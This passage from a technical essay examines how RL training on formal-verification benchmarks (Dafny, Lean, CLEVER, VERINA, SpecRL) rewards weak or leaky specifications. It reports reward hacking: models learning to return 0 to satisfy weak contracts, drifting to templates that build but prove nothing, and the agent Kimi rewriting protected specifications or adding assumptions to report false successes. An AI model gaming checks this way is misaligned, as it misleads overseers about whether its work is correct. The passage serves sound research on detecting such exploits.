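The model didn't change the contract in either case. The third step in the earlier argument against generated specifications, that the generator chooses the specification, was therefore false here, yet the pass on the packing problem was still meaningless. Keeping a contract out of the model's reach ensures that training doesn't change its requirements, but whether those requirements are sufficient depends on whoever wrote them.

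Other language models did much of the specification writing. Tan took his tasks from a collection that Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues describe in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025). They built it partly by having models turn ordinary programming problems into formal specifications. They used a model as a judge to catch translations that had trivialised the original, and inspected a random sample by hand. The sample still contained a handful of specifications with trivial solutions, some because the translation had lost information and some because the human-written original was incomplete. From APPS, the set of programming problems that Tan used, they generated 883 Dafny tasks and kept 677 after compiling, formatting and quality checks. Tan's 618 and 265 tasks add up to 883, so his run probably included the 206 tasks that those checks had removed.

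### How training finds a weak contract

The model doesn't need to notice that a contract is weak. Tan's training method, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples eight programs for each task and compares their rewards with one another. Each program gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose seven of the eight programs for the packing problem are serious attempts. They build, but Dafny cannot prove them because each lacks a loop invariant, so each earns a reward of 0.1. The eighth returns 0 and earns 1.0. The mean reward is 0.2125 and the standard deviation is about 0.298, so the eighth program has an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. The update therefore makes the model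 more likely to return 0 and less likely to attempt the problem.

Weak contracts also have a disproportionate influence on training. If all eight programs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. When the reward is either 1 or 0 and each program verifies with probability *p*, Tan gives the probability that a group of *K* programs contains both successes and failures as 1 − *p*^*K* − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For eight programs, that is about 8% when *p* is 0.01 and over 99% when *p* is 0.5. Early in training, a model that can hardly write Dafny will almost never verify a program against a demanding contract, so it learns mostly from tasks that are easy or exploitable. Partial credit for programs that build reduces this problem, but Tan found that it also led the model to drift towards templates that built reliably and proved nothing.

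Research on other kinds of checker supports the same conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors in language-model training, concludes that the error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one set of arithmetic experiments it describes, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time. A contract such as `ensures result >= 0` is exploitable because it accepts the same wrong answer every time, and a model is likely to try that answer by chance.

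### Strict success and hack rate

Tan proposes two measures that go beyond the raw pass. *Strict success* requires three things at once:

- Dafny verifies the program.
- The protected parts of the task are unchanged. These are the method's signature and types, its `requires` and `ensures` clauses, and any annotations about termination or about which memory the method may touch.
- The program contains no forbidden constructs, such as `assume false`, an unconstrained `assume` or `{:verify false}`.

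The *hack rate* is the share of raw passes that are not strict successes. If 200 programs verify and 50 of them pass only because the model replaced `ensures sorted(a)` with `ensures true`, the hack rate is 25%.

By these definitions, both exploits above are strict successes. The program that returns 0 verifies, leaves its contract unchanged and assumes nothing, so it would not count toward the hack rate. Tan describes the second condition as preserving the *intended* specification, but the check can only compare the submission with the contract supplied with the task. The measures catch tampering, and he acknowledges that such filters cannot fully detect a contract that was too weak or too revealing from the start. He reports rewards and pass rates but no measured hack rate.

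The same division appears in a larger and more recent training run. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extract the specification from each submitted program and require it to match the original exactly. They set the scores so that the model never gains by cheating. A verified program with its specification intact scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only after a change to the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2. They also count the proof obligations before the model starts, so it cannot get credit for adding easy ones, such as the loop invariant `true`.

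Under this scheme, a 35-billion-parameter model's verification rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out code-generation tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. The audit makes it unlikely that altered contracts explain the gain, but it cannot show how many of the original contracts were adequate.

In a further experiment, the model had to fix a real issue in a Python project and also write and verify a separate program capturing the behaviour the fix required. In the run that fixed the most held-out issues, up to 88.1% of the separate programs verified, but at most 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's own tests, which the model never saw. This gap gives some idea of how far passing verification can be from producing the result a user wants, but it doesn't measure only the effect of weak specifications, because the verifier never examined the fix itself.

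### Filtering the tasks

Since the weakness lay in the tasks, Tan filtered them. He widened the pool to all 2,334 Dafny tasks that Bursuc's team had kept and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each from 0 to 3 on three scales: how difficult it was, how faithfully the contract matched the English description, and how much the contract gave away. He kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and deliberately tolerated some leakage. This left 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing. Only 29% of the APPS tasks passed the filter, compared with 58% of those from other sources. The filter also removed tasks for being too easy, so these figures don't show how many contracts were faulty.

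Tan trained the 7-billion-parameter model again on the filtered tasks. Its average held-out reward started at 0.003, reached 0.247 at step 120 and fell to 0.097 by step 150. The drop from 0.581 in the first result can't be attributed to removing exploits alone, because the filtered tasks were harder as well as better specified, and Tan had also changed the model's answer format. Based on the formula for mixed groups, the result may also have been poor because removing the exploitable tasks removed many of the tasks on which a weak model could earn any reward.

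A later run let the model see Dafny's error messages and try again, up to four attempts. A success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75. Changing the contract or bypassing the proof now carried a penalty of 0.5. After training, the model passed verification on 31.1% of the held-out tasks within four attempts.

The thesis's abstract presents this as a rise in the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 9.7% is the 0.097 above, an average reward that includes partial credit. The reward could have averaged that much even if no program had verified, provided nearly all of them built. The figure also comes from the 7-billion-parameter model with a single attempt, whereas the later run used a newer 30-billion-parameter model. Tan warns against attributing the difference to feedback alone.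 The fairer baseline is the larger model before training, which verified 5.4% of the tasks within four attempts.

The improvement from 5.4% to 31.1% came mostly from better first attempts. In the held-out logs, 87 of the 90 successful runs verified on the first attempt, and only three of the 233 runs that failed the first attempt succeeded later. Because the contract stayed fixed, retries did not carry the risk from the earlier calculation, in which each retry came with a new contract. But they did give the model more chances to stumble on an exploit in any weak contract that the filter had missed.

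We don't know how many weak contracts the language model missed when it rated them, and even the human reviewers in Lahiri's 2024 study missed some. For the first run, the code from the five logged tasks proves that the exploits happened, but five tasks are too few to estimate what share of the passes was empty.

### Rewarding a model for a demanding contract

Tan's model could exploit a weak contract but not improve it. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task by giving a model a working Dafny method without its contract and training it to write the contract, along with the invariants needed for the proof. Verification alone would not work as a reward, because `ensures true` always verifies, so the reward also includes a measure of how much the contract rules out.

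The tests, called *spectests*, are built before training begins, and each pairs an input with a wrong output. A language model proposes inputs for the method, and running the method gives the correct outputs. A language model then suggests wrong outputs that a weak contract might allow. The method always returns the same output for the same input, so it can never produce the wrong one, and a good contract should reject the pair.

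The reward then accumulates in stages:

- 0.05 if the answer contains a Dafny program;
- a further 0.15 if it compiles;
- a further 0.30 if it verifies;
- up to 0.50 more, in proportion to the share of spectests that the contract rejects.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a method that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Three of their four spectests use the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], whose correct output is 5, and the other uses an empty array. The rewards in the last column follow from the stages above.

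| Contract | Output 14 | Output 100 | Output 3 | Empty array, output 99 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | 0 |
| If the array is not empty, the result is at least as large as every element | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts | 0.625 |
| The same, and the result is one of the elements | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | 0.875 |
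| The same, and the result for an empty array is −1 | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 1.0 |

The last three contracts would be indistinguishable to a reward based only on Dafny's verdict, as all of them verify.

`ensures true` scores 0 because of a separate rule. Under the stages alone, it would earn 0.50 because the program compiles and verifies, while a serious contract that Dafny failed to prove would earn 0.20. Training would soon push the model towards trivial contracts. Huang and colleagues therefore give 0 to any answer that has a vacuous clause such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, changes the method, or contains an `assume` statement. This rule covers the most blatant cases, but if it missed a contract such as `ensures m >= -1`, where `m` is the result, that contract would still earn 0.50 despite barely constraining `m` and rejecting none of the four spectests.

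The verification stage is also needed, because a contract that rejected every output would pass all the spectests, which contain only wrong outputs. When the researchers removed the reward for verification from a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of spectests rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer of the contracts verified than before reinforcement learning.

On 232 longer programs derived from contest problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's contracts rejected 18.2% of the spectests before this training and 24.3% after it. The share that verified nearly doubled, to 10.4%. Both figures are still low, so the training improves the contracts but doesn't make them reliable.

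In the same study, the researchers trained another version of the model with a reward for proving that its contract implied a reference contract, the check from s_gen to s_ref described earlier. That version rejected only 17.6% of the spectests. One example shows how such a reward can stop encouraging stronger contracts. A method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns `found`. The reference contract guarantees that a matching item exists if `found` is true, but it guarantees nothing if `found` is false, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. The reference contract rejects two of eight spectests. A contract that also covered a match in the first position rejected five and earned the full reward, because it was already stronger than the reference. SpecRL's reward could still increase, and its model went on to write the full "if and only if" condition, which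 rejects all eight.

However, SpecRL measures a contract against the program, which may be wrong. It would give the highest score to `ensures result == 0` for Tan's solution to the packing problem, because that program can only return 0. The spectests are also a finite sample, about a dozen per program, so a contract can reject them all and still be too weak.

### Measuring the damage with an exact checker

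Tan could see that his reward no longer matched the task, but he had no correct score with which to measure the gap. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) constructs a setting that has one. The model explains decisions made by an access-control policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features were responsible for each decision. The exact score rewards an explanation for citing those features and no others.

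The researchers then trained models with about 4 billion parameters against deliberately flawed versions of this checker. They also scored every output with the exact checker but didn't use those scores in training. One lenient version checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to fix the decision. A model can always satisfy this by citing more features, since adding features never makes a sufficient list insufficient. The models learned to cite more, with the average number of features rising from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another.

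On 96 held-out cases, the lenient checker gave the first of these models a final score of 0.940, but the model's exact score was 0.667. Its exact score before training was 0.731, so training against the lenient checker had made its explanations worse. Models trained for the same number of steps on the exact score averaged 0.871.

Among checkers equally likely to prefer the worse of two explanations, those that scored too generously did more harm than those that scored too harshly. A weak contract also errs on the generous side. When the researchers repeated the run with the generous checker using other models and software, it scored below the exact-reward control in all ten repetitions, and clearly below it in seven. The loss was much smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and they could not explain why. Because the task was to explain decisions, not to write verified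 code, the direction of the effect is a better guide to Dafny training than its size.

Exploitable checkers don't always make a model worse. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a study in which leaky unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems. Tan's figures cannot show whether his first model's ability rose, fell or stayed the same, because the held-out tasks came from the same source as the training tasks and had the same kinds of weak contract.

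## CLEVER: checking generated specifications against a hidden reference

Language models wrote many of the contracts in Tan's training run, and some of those contracts required almost nothing. For the *CLEVER* benchmark (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people wrote Lean specifications by hand for 161 of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks. These specifications serve as an answer key, so the benchmark can test both whether a model understood the task and whether its code is correct.

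### The four steps

For each task, the model has to do four things:

1. write a Lean specification from the English description;
2. prove that this specification is equivalent to the human-written reference;
3. write a program;
4. prove that the program meets the reference.

Lean checks both proofs, and a task counts as solved only if both pass. The model writes its own specification without seeing the reference, but it must see the reference afterwards to prove the two equivalent.

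The equivalence theorem in step 2 states that, for every program, the program meets the generated specification on all inputs if and only if it meets the reference on all inputs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) points out a gap in this check. If no program can meet either specification, the theorem is true even if the two specifications are unrelated. Step 4 covers this case because it requires the model to prove that its program meets the reference, which would be impossible.

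Problem 53, which asks for the sum of two integers, is short enough to show in full. In simplified form:

```
reference:                res - x - y = 0
generated specification:  impl x y = x + y
program:                  x + y
```

Thakur and colleagues wrote the reference with subtraction so that it would not contain the answer. The equivalence proof moves *x* and *y* to the other side of the equation, and the correctness proof shows that (*x* + *y*) − *x* − *y* is 0.

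If a model misread the task and wrote *x* − *y* in both its specification and its program, it could easily prove that the program meets the specification. But the proofs against the reference would require (*x* − *y*) − *x* − *y* = 0, which holds only when *y* is 0, so steps 2 and 4 would both fail.

If step 2 succeeds, it makes no logical difference which specification the program is proved against, because any program that meets one also meets the other. The choice matters when step 2 fails. Thakur and colleagues wanted the evaluation of the program to be "independent of the ability of the model to generate the correct specification". A model that gets the specification wrong can still prove its code correct, and the researchers can see which of the two went wrong. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), another Lean benchmark, also uses the reference specification, but to stop a model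 from writing code and a specification that are the same by definition, which would make the proof trivial.

### Specifications that a model can copy

A model that has seen the reference might copy its program from it. Thakur and colleagues therefore tried to write declarative specifications, which give no way to compute the result. They contrast two specifications for the *n*th Fibonacci number. The core of the computable one is:

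```
match n with
| 0      => result = 0
| 1      => result = 1
| n' + 2 => result = implementation n' + implementation (n' + 1)
```

Deleting `result =` from each line turns this into a working program. The proof then consists of unfolding definitions. Lean replaces each name with what it stands for, which makes the two sides of every equation identical. Tan's model did much the same when it called the helper function in the farm contract.

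The declarative version, with a shortened name, defines a relation:

```
inductive fib : Nat → Nat → Prop
| base0 : fib 0 0
| base1 : fib 1 1
| step  : ∀ n f₁ f₂, fib n f₁ → fib (n + 1) f₂ → fib (n + 2) (f₁ + f₂)
```

Here the relation `fib n r` means that `r` is the *n*th Fibonacci number, and the three rules generate every true `fib` statement. For instance, the last rule gives `fib 2 1` from `fib 0 0` and `fib 1 1`. The specification requires `fib n r` to be true when `r` is the program's result for `n`. Lean cannot run a relation to compute a number, so the model has to write its own function and prove that the function's results satisfy the relation.

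Thakur and colleagues describe this version as free of leakage, which slightly overstates it. The declarative form prevents literal copying and one-line proofs, but the last line still contains the recurrence, and any programmer could write the code from it. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) set a stricter rule in *VeriEquivBench*, a Dafny benchmark. They banned recursive definitions from the detailed specifications that they had a model write.

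Some tasks can't be specified declaratively. The MD5 checksum, for example, is a fixed scrambling of the input's bits, so its specification has to describe the same computation that the program performs. Thakur and colleagues left that task out of CLEVER.

Their other example is a task that takes a list `q` and a number `w` and returns true exactly when the list is a palindrome and its sum is at most `w`. The computable specification is one line:

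```
result ↔ (Palindrome q ∧ sum q ≤ w)
```

GPT-4o copied everything to the right of the arrow into its program, and a short proof by unfolding and simplification went through. The authors then rewrote the specification as four implications:

```
(result → Palindrome q) ∧ (result → sum q ≤ w) ∧
(¬ Palindrome q → ¬ result) ∧ (¬ (sum q ≤ w) → ¬ result)
```

This time GPT-4o wrote a program that compares the list with its reverse. The proof now had to connect that comparison with the library's definition of a palindrome, and GPT-4o's attempt did not compile. Thakur and colleagues present this as a success for declarative specifications, because the model could no longer succeed by copying.

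But the rewritten specification is weaker than the original. Its second line repeats the first in reverse: "if the list is not a palindrome, the result is not true" means the same as "if the result is true, the list is a palindrome". All four clauses limit when the result may be true, but none requires it to be true, so a program that always returns false meets the specification and would be easy to prove correct. The one-line version did not have this fault, because its double arrow works in both directions. The rewrite removed the leak but introduced a weakness of the kind the benchmark was meant to exclude. Other references had problems too, and Sosso and colleagues later found 80 of the 161 to be arguably wrong.

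The weakness is easy to miss because the specification looks thorough and had been reviewed. Annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing one another's, or about 107 hours for all 161 tasks. A programmer could write most of the functions in a few minutes, but some of the harder specifications took over an hour each.

Thakur and colleagues wanted to avoid specifications written by a language model, which can be too weak to rule out wrong programs. They reproduce a task from FVAPPS, a collection of 4,715 Lean problems with such specifications. The program must find the smallest sum of money that will win every vote in an election, where some voters need payment and others follow the crowd. The theorems require only that the answer is not negative, is no larger than the cost of paying everyone, and is 0 in some simple cases. A program that always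 returns 0 satisfies all of them, just as it satisfied the packing contract in Tan's run.

### The original results

Thakur and colleagues gave each model ten minutes per task for all four steps. They tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and also combined two of them with COPRA, an agent that searches for proofs step by step.

| | Best result (of 161) | Obtained with |
|---|---|---|
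| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 3 | GPT-4o with COPRA |
| Program proved to meet the reference | 14 | Claude 3.7 with COPRA |
| Both | 1 | several of the models |

The only task solved end to end was the addition problem above. A model often could not prove its program correct on the tasks where it could prove its specification equivalent, so few tasks had a chance of passing both checks.

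These figures are out of date. By May 2026, Sosso and colleagues had used Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 59 of the 161 tasks, despite the faulty references.

CLEVER counts a failed search for an equivalence proof as a failure, so its score mixes skill at writing specifications with skill at proving theorems. The low scores in 2025 therefore didn't show that the models misunderstood the tasks. Claude 3.7, working without COPRA, wrote specifications that compiled for 87% of the tasks but proved only one of them equivalent. The others may have been wrong, or Claude may have failed to find a proof that exists. Equivalence proofs were also harder to write than correctness proofs. With COPRA, Claude's successful equivalence proofs averaged about 30 lines, compared with 14 for correctness proofs. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which scores specifications from both CLEVER and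 VERINA, records a failed search for an equivalence proof as inconclusive.

### VERINA's objection

Ye and colleagues raise a more basic objection to CLEVER. Its method assumes that a sound and complete reference specification already exists, and in that case, they write, there is "little practical value in generating another".

That is true of the developer, but a benchmark measures how well a model writes specifications on tasks where someone has worked out the answer, to give people some idea of what to expect on tasks where nobody has. VERINA's 189 tasks also each come with a reference specification, reviewed by at least two of the authors, and both the generated specification and the generated code are checked against it.

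The objection does reveal a limit of both benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, the best model in VERINA's 2025 tests, wrote a sound and complete specification 52.3% of the time. A developer who knows this figure still can't tell whether o3's specification for a new task is sound and complete.

### Soundness and completeness

VERINA avoids the difficulty with equivalence proofs by splitting the comparison into four parts and accepting evidence from tests. A generated specification is *sound* if every program it accepts is one that the reference accepts, and *complete* if it accepts every program that the reference accepts. Ye and colleagues define this separately for each half of the contract:

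| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Pre_ref implies Pre_gen | Pre_gen implies Pre_ref |
| Postcondition | Pre_ref and Post_gen imply Post_ref | Pre_ref and Post_ref imply Post_gen |

The "sound" column contains the two conditions given earlier for proving that s_gen implies s_ref. A specification that fails them is too weak, or wrong altogether. The "complete" column adds the converse, that s_ref implies s_gen, which fails when a specification is too strong.

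One VERINA task is to remove the element at position `k` from an array, counting from 0. The reference precondition is that `k` is less than the array's size. If a model writes `k < size - 1` instead, the precondition is unsound because it excludes the last element, which is `k` = 4 in an array of five, and a program could mishandle that case and still pass. If the model writes `k < size + 1`, the precondition is incomplete because the program must also handle `k` = 5, where there is nothing to remove.

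The postcondition works the same way. Removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. Suppose a model's postcondition requires the right length and keeps the elements before position 2 unchanged, but doesn't constrain the ones after it. It then also accepts [1, 2, 4, 4]. VERINA includes this output among its negative tests, so the postcondition fails on soundness.

The evaluator first asks a language model to prove each of the four relations. If that fails, it checks them on test cases, with a median of five correct and twelve incorrect cases per task. Where Lean cannot decide a case directly, the evaluator tries up to 1,000 generated values. With the provers of 2025, nearly all the results came from the tests. Proofs established soundness and completeness for at most 3.7% of the specifications written by o4-mini, compared with 51% by testing. About 21% had a counterexample,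 24% did not compile, and 7% remained undecided. Ye and colleagues examined 20 specifications that had passed the tests without a proof and agreed with the tests every time, though a sample of 20 can't rule out an error rate of several per cent.

The precondition and postcondition scores need to be read together. Nair and colleagues constructed a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct test output and rejected every incorrect one, but whose precondition accepted none of the required inputs. It would get a perfect postcondition score while placing no obligation on any program. VERINA's precondition score would expose this flaw. Nair and colleagues built the example deliberately, so it doesn't show how often models make the mistake.

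### A score that needs no reference

Zeng and colleagues wanted a check that would also work where nobody has written a reference. Their *equivalence score* compares the generated specification with the generated code and asks whether each determines the other. It has two parts:

- the code meets the specification, which is ordinary verification;
- any result that the specification allows is the result that the code returns.

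If both hold, then for every permitted input exactly one result satisfies the postcondition, and the code returns it.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the second part with a method `Max`, which returns the larger of two integers but has the weak postcondition `max >= a`. With the variables renamed, the script that Dafny has to verify is:

```
method CompareMax(a: int, b: int)
{
  var allowed: int := *;
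  assume allowed >= a;
  var returned := Max(a, b);
  assert allowed == returned;
}
```

The first line of the body chooses an arbitrary number, and the `assume` line restricts it to values that the postcondition allows. This `assume` is part of the test, so it doesn't bypass the proof. The script then calls the method and asserts that its result equals the chosen number. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the postcondition allows 4 and 7 as well as 5, so the assertion fails and the pair gets no score. If the contract also required the result to be at least *b* and to equal one of the two inputs, only 5 would be allowed.

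The check finds weak contracts even in programs written by experts. Of 50 such Dafny programs from an existing benchmark, 14 failed the check or could not complete it. In one, the contract did not require an array to keep its length. The researchers repaired eight of the 14 by strengthening the postconditions. Unlike a reference, the score does not require anyone to spend 40 minutes on each task, so Zeng and colleagues could include 2,389 problems.

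The check's limits come from what it compares. The table shows its results on some of the earlier contracts, alongside the results of comparing those contracts with a correct reference, as CLEVER and VERINA attempt to do. The results assume that the prover finds every proof that exists.

| Generated contract | Generated code | Comparison with a correct reference | Equivalence score |
|---|---|---|---|
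| Sort: `ensures true` | correct | rejects | rejects |
| Sort: increasing order | correct | rejects | rejects |
| Sort: increasing order, same items | correct | accepts | accepts |
| Sort: `requires false` | anything | rejects | accepts |
| Sort: decreasing order, same items | sorts in decreasing order | rejects | accepts |
| Search: any position that holds the value, as the user wanted | correct | accepts | rejects |

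`requires false` passes because it leaves no permitted input on which the code and the specification could disagree. The search contract fails because it allows two answers when a value occurs twice, even though both are correct. One CLEVER task also allows multiple answers. It asks for an approximate root of a polynomial and accepts any number that brings the polynomial close enough to zero. The equivalence score would push a model to write an overly strong contract that demands one particular answer.

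The decreasing sort is the more serious failure, because the score cannot detect a misreading that the code and the specification share. Any deterministic program matches a contract that requires exactly the output it computes. A wrong program can therefore have a matching contract, so the earlier argument against generated specifications still applies. Zeng and colleagues found such pairs when they tested three leading models on their set of newly invented problems. GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching pairs, 2.65% within four attempts, but often because it had solved a simpler problem than the one described.

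One of their examples asks how many ways there are to arrange *N* players in a tournament bracket. A model's code returned 2^(*N* − 1), and its contract required exactly that:

```
ensures count == exponential(2, |players|-1)
```

The code and the contract agree on every input, and both are wrong. With three players, any one of them could sit out the first match, so the number of arrangements has to be a multiple of 3, but the formula gives 4. The model had counted the possible match outcomes in a fixed bracket. The code had also passed 85% of the unit tests that a model had written for it.

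Zeng and colleagues anticipate this problem and add a second step, in which one model translates the specification back into English and another compares the translation with the original request. For the bracket task, Grok 4 correctly described the specification as a count of match outcomes, and Claude 4 rated its agreement with the request at 5 out of 100. The low score is correct, but the explanation printed with it is about mountain peaks and ski-resort revenues, so it evidently belongs to a different task. Anyone who read the translation beside the request could see the error, but it is less clear whether the judging model detected it.

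## The CLEVER audit: errors in half of the reference specifications

A score on CLEVER depends on the references being right. People had written and reviewed every reference, which Thakur and colleagues wrote would "ensure completeness and robustness". Sosso and colleagues, at Aarhus University, then had three AI agents attempt the whole benchmark and report any entry that seemed impossible. Their audit, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, lists 80 of the 161 references as arguably wrong. It also lists 4 entries that are impossible to solve as written and 13 whose English description has another valid reading. Two entries are on two lists, so 95 have at least one problem. Thakur and colleagues reviewed the findings and accepted all of them.

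### How the agents reported a fault

The audit grew out of a smaller experiment, in which the researchers gave several provers 49 CLEVER problems that already had both a specification and a program. The provers found 17 errors in them. Claude sometimes proposed a correction and proved the corrected statement without being asked.

For the full audit, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in the OpenHands framework. Each agent could compile Lean files and search Lean's library, and had one attempt at each task. The time limit was one hour, or four hours for Kimi, which ran on slower hardware.

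After trying to prove its own specification equivalent to the reference, the agent had to give one of four verdicts:

- the proof is complete;
- the agent found no proof;
- the two specifications differ, but both are valid readings of the description;
- at least one specification contradicts the description or its test cases.

For either of the last two, the agent had to supply a rigorous argument, usually a concrete counterexample.

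The agents could report a faulty reference but were not allowed to change it. In early runs, Kimi often made changes anyway, by rewriting a protected specification or adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. The researchers added a check that compared the file with the original, restored any protected text that had been changed and told the agent to continue.

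### Slips in Lean and errors of meaning

Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain slips in translating an idea into Lean. Entry 49, which asks for the remainder when 2^*n* is divided by *p*, has the most common one. Thakur and colleagues wrote this reference, shown in simplified form:

```
0 < p ∧ result < p ∧ (∃ k, p * k + result = 2 ^ n)
```

The symbol `∧` means "and", and `∃ k` means "there is a number k such that". Division by zero has no remainder, so the author evidently wanted to exclude *p* = 0. A CLEVER specification has no separate `requires` clause, and the usual way to exclude an input is an arrow, which means "if … then":

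```
0 < p → (result < p ∧ ∃ k, p * k + result = 2 ^ n)
```

With the arrow, the specification requires nothing when *p* is 0. With "and", it requires *p* to be positive, but *p* is an input that the program doesn't control. The correctness theorem covers every *n* and *p*, including *p* = 0, so no program can satisfy this version.

A missing pair of brackets can have the opposite effect. Entry 45 asks for the area of a triangle with side `a` and height `h`:

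```
a = 0 → result = 0 ∧
(a ≠ 0 → (2 * result) / a = h)
```

Lean groups "and" before "if … then", so the whole second line applies only when `a` is 0. The specification requires nothing for a triangle with any other side length, and a program that always returns 0 would pass.

The table covers all 80 references. Five of them have two faults each, so the counts add up to 85.

| Fault | References | Example |
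|---|---|---|
| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | remainder when *p* = 0 |
| Missing brackets | 12 | triangle area |
| Covers inputs for which no result is acceptable | 7 | malformed text |
| Whole-number arithmetic loses information | 4 | a score that should be negative becomes 0 |
| Reading past the end of a list gives a default value | 4 | an empty string yields the letter A, which counts as a vowel |
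| Other encoding slips | 8 | a list must have a negative length |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | smallest prime instead of largest |
| Missing requirement | 12 | a program may drop repeated items |
| Unwanted requirement | 2 | tolerance too tight for a rounded answer |

Most of these slips are hard to spot by reading, because the text looks like what the author meant and Lean compiles it without errors. By contrast, the faults in the specifications that Claude wrote were almost all in the meaning, most often a missing constraint. The number of faulty specifications fell from 10 to 2 when the prompt included guidelines and test cases.

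Sosso and colleagues recommend combining random tests with an AI reviewer to check for encoding errors while people are still writing the reference specifications. Another team's random testing had already flagged 18 of CLEVER's entries, so random testing catches some of these errors but probably not most of them.

### Two valid readings

In 13 entries, the reference is sound but none of the agent's valid specifications matched it. The task in entry 0 is to determine whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The description doesn't specify the answer for a list with fewer than two numbers. The reference allows any answer in that case, whereas the agent's specification requires "false". The task in entry 29 is to find the strings in a list that start with a given prefix. The description doesn't specify their order, and the reference allows any, but the agent's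 specification requires the original order.

In such cases, the two specifications cannot be proved equivalent, even though the agent's may be safe to use. When Claude worked from the descriptions alone, it reported 22 mismatches of this kind. In 15 of them, its specification was strictly stronger than the reference, so the one-way check that s_gen implies s_ref would have accepted it.

To find the reading used in the reference, the researchers had Claude write up to four specifications for each of 105 entries that were still unmatched. Only 15 of the resulting 290 specifications proved equivalent to the reference, and these covered 11 entries. Sosso and colleagues conclude that the description has to commit to one reading before anyone scores an answer. One way they suggest to do this is to have a model repeatedly find and resolve ambiguities in the description until none remain.

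The four entries listed as unsolvable have problems in parts of the benchmark that the agent can't fix by writing a different specification or program. Two depend on conjectures that were still open, one about the Collatz sequence and one about whether there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers. The Fibonacci problem is already mentioned in CLEVER's task description. A third entry comes with a faulty helper function.

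The fourth asks for a root of a polynomial and requires the program to return a rational number, although some polynomials, such as *x*³ + 2, have no rational root. The agents' specifications all required an exact root, while the reference accepts an approximate one. The description never mentions approximation, so this entry is also among the 13 mismatches. Calling the reference unsolvable seems too strong, because a rational number close enough to a root always exists. In the earlier experiment, Claude wrote a program designed to find one.

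### Equivalence between two impossible specifications

The gap in CLEVER's equivalence theorem would remain even if someone repaired every reference. Write *P* for the reference, *Q* for the generated specification, *f* for a program and *x* for an input. The theorem is:

```
∀ f, (∀ x, P f x) ↔ (∀ x, Q f x)
```

In words, a program meets *P* on all inputs exactly when it meets *Q* on all inputs. Entry 67 shows how this can fail. The program receives a string such as "5 apples and 6 oranges" and the total number of fruits, say 19, and must return the number of mangoes, here 8. The reference specification requires that some numbers `x` and `y` add up to the total minus the result, and that the string reads "x apples and y oranges".

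Suppose a generated specification also requires the string to have this form but then requires the answer to be 0 every time. It is plainly wrong, yet it is equivalent to the reference according to the theorem:

1. Take the string "hello". No `x` and `y` turn "x apples and y oranges" into "hello", so the reference rejects every result.
2. The statement "*f* meets *P* on all inputs" is therefore false for every program *f*.
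3. The generated specification also rejects every result for "hello", so "*f* meets *Q* on all inputs" is false for every *f* too.
4. "If and only if" is true when both sides are false. The theorem therefore holds for every *f*, and Lean accepts the proof.

A good specification allows any output for "hello" and requires the right number of mangoes otherwise. Some program meets this specification on all inputs, but no program meets the reference, so the theorem is false. With this reference, the test accepts only specifications that no program can meet.

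Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences, one on entry 67 and one on the entry with the faulty helper. Both passed the specification stage, and only the separate correctness proof kept them from counting as full solutions.

Sosso and colleagues propose two repairs. One is a *pointwise* statement, which compares the specifications at each input separately:

```
∀ f x, P f x ↔ Q f x
```

For the inputs "5 apples and 6 oranges" and 19, a program that returns 8 satisfies the reference specification but not the bad one, which requires 0. The pointwise statement is therefore false, so the bad specification fails.

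This repair would cause trouble for some sound references. Entry 8 asks for the sum and product of a list, and its reference defines the sum by calling the program again on the rest of the list. A program that returns a sum of 2 for the empty list and 5 for [3] meets the reference's sum condition at [3], because 5 − 2 = 3. A generated specification that directly requires the sum of [3] to be 3 rejects the program. The two specifications agree when applied to all inputs, because the reference also requires 0 for the empty list, but the pointwise statement would treat them as different.

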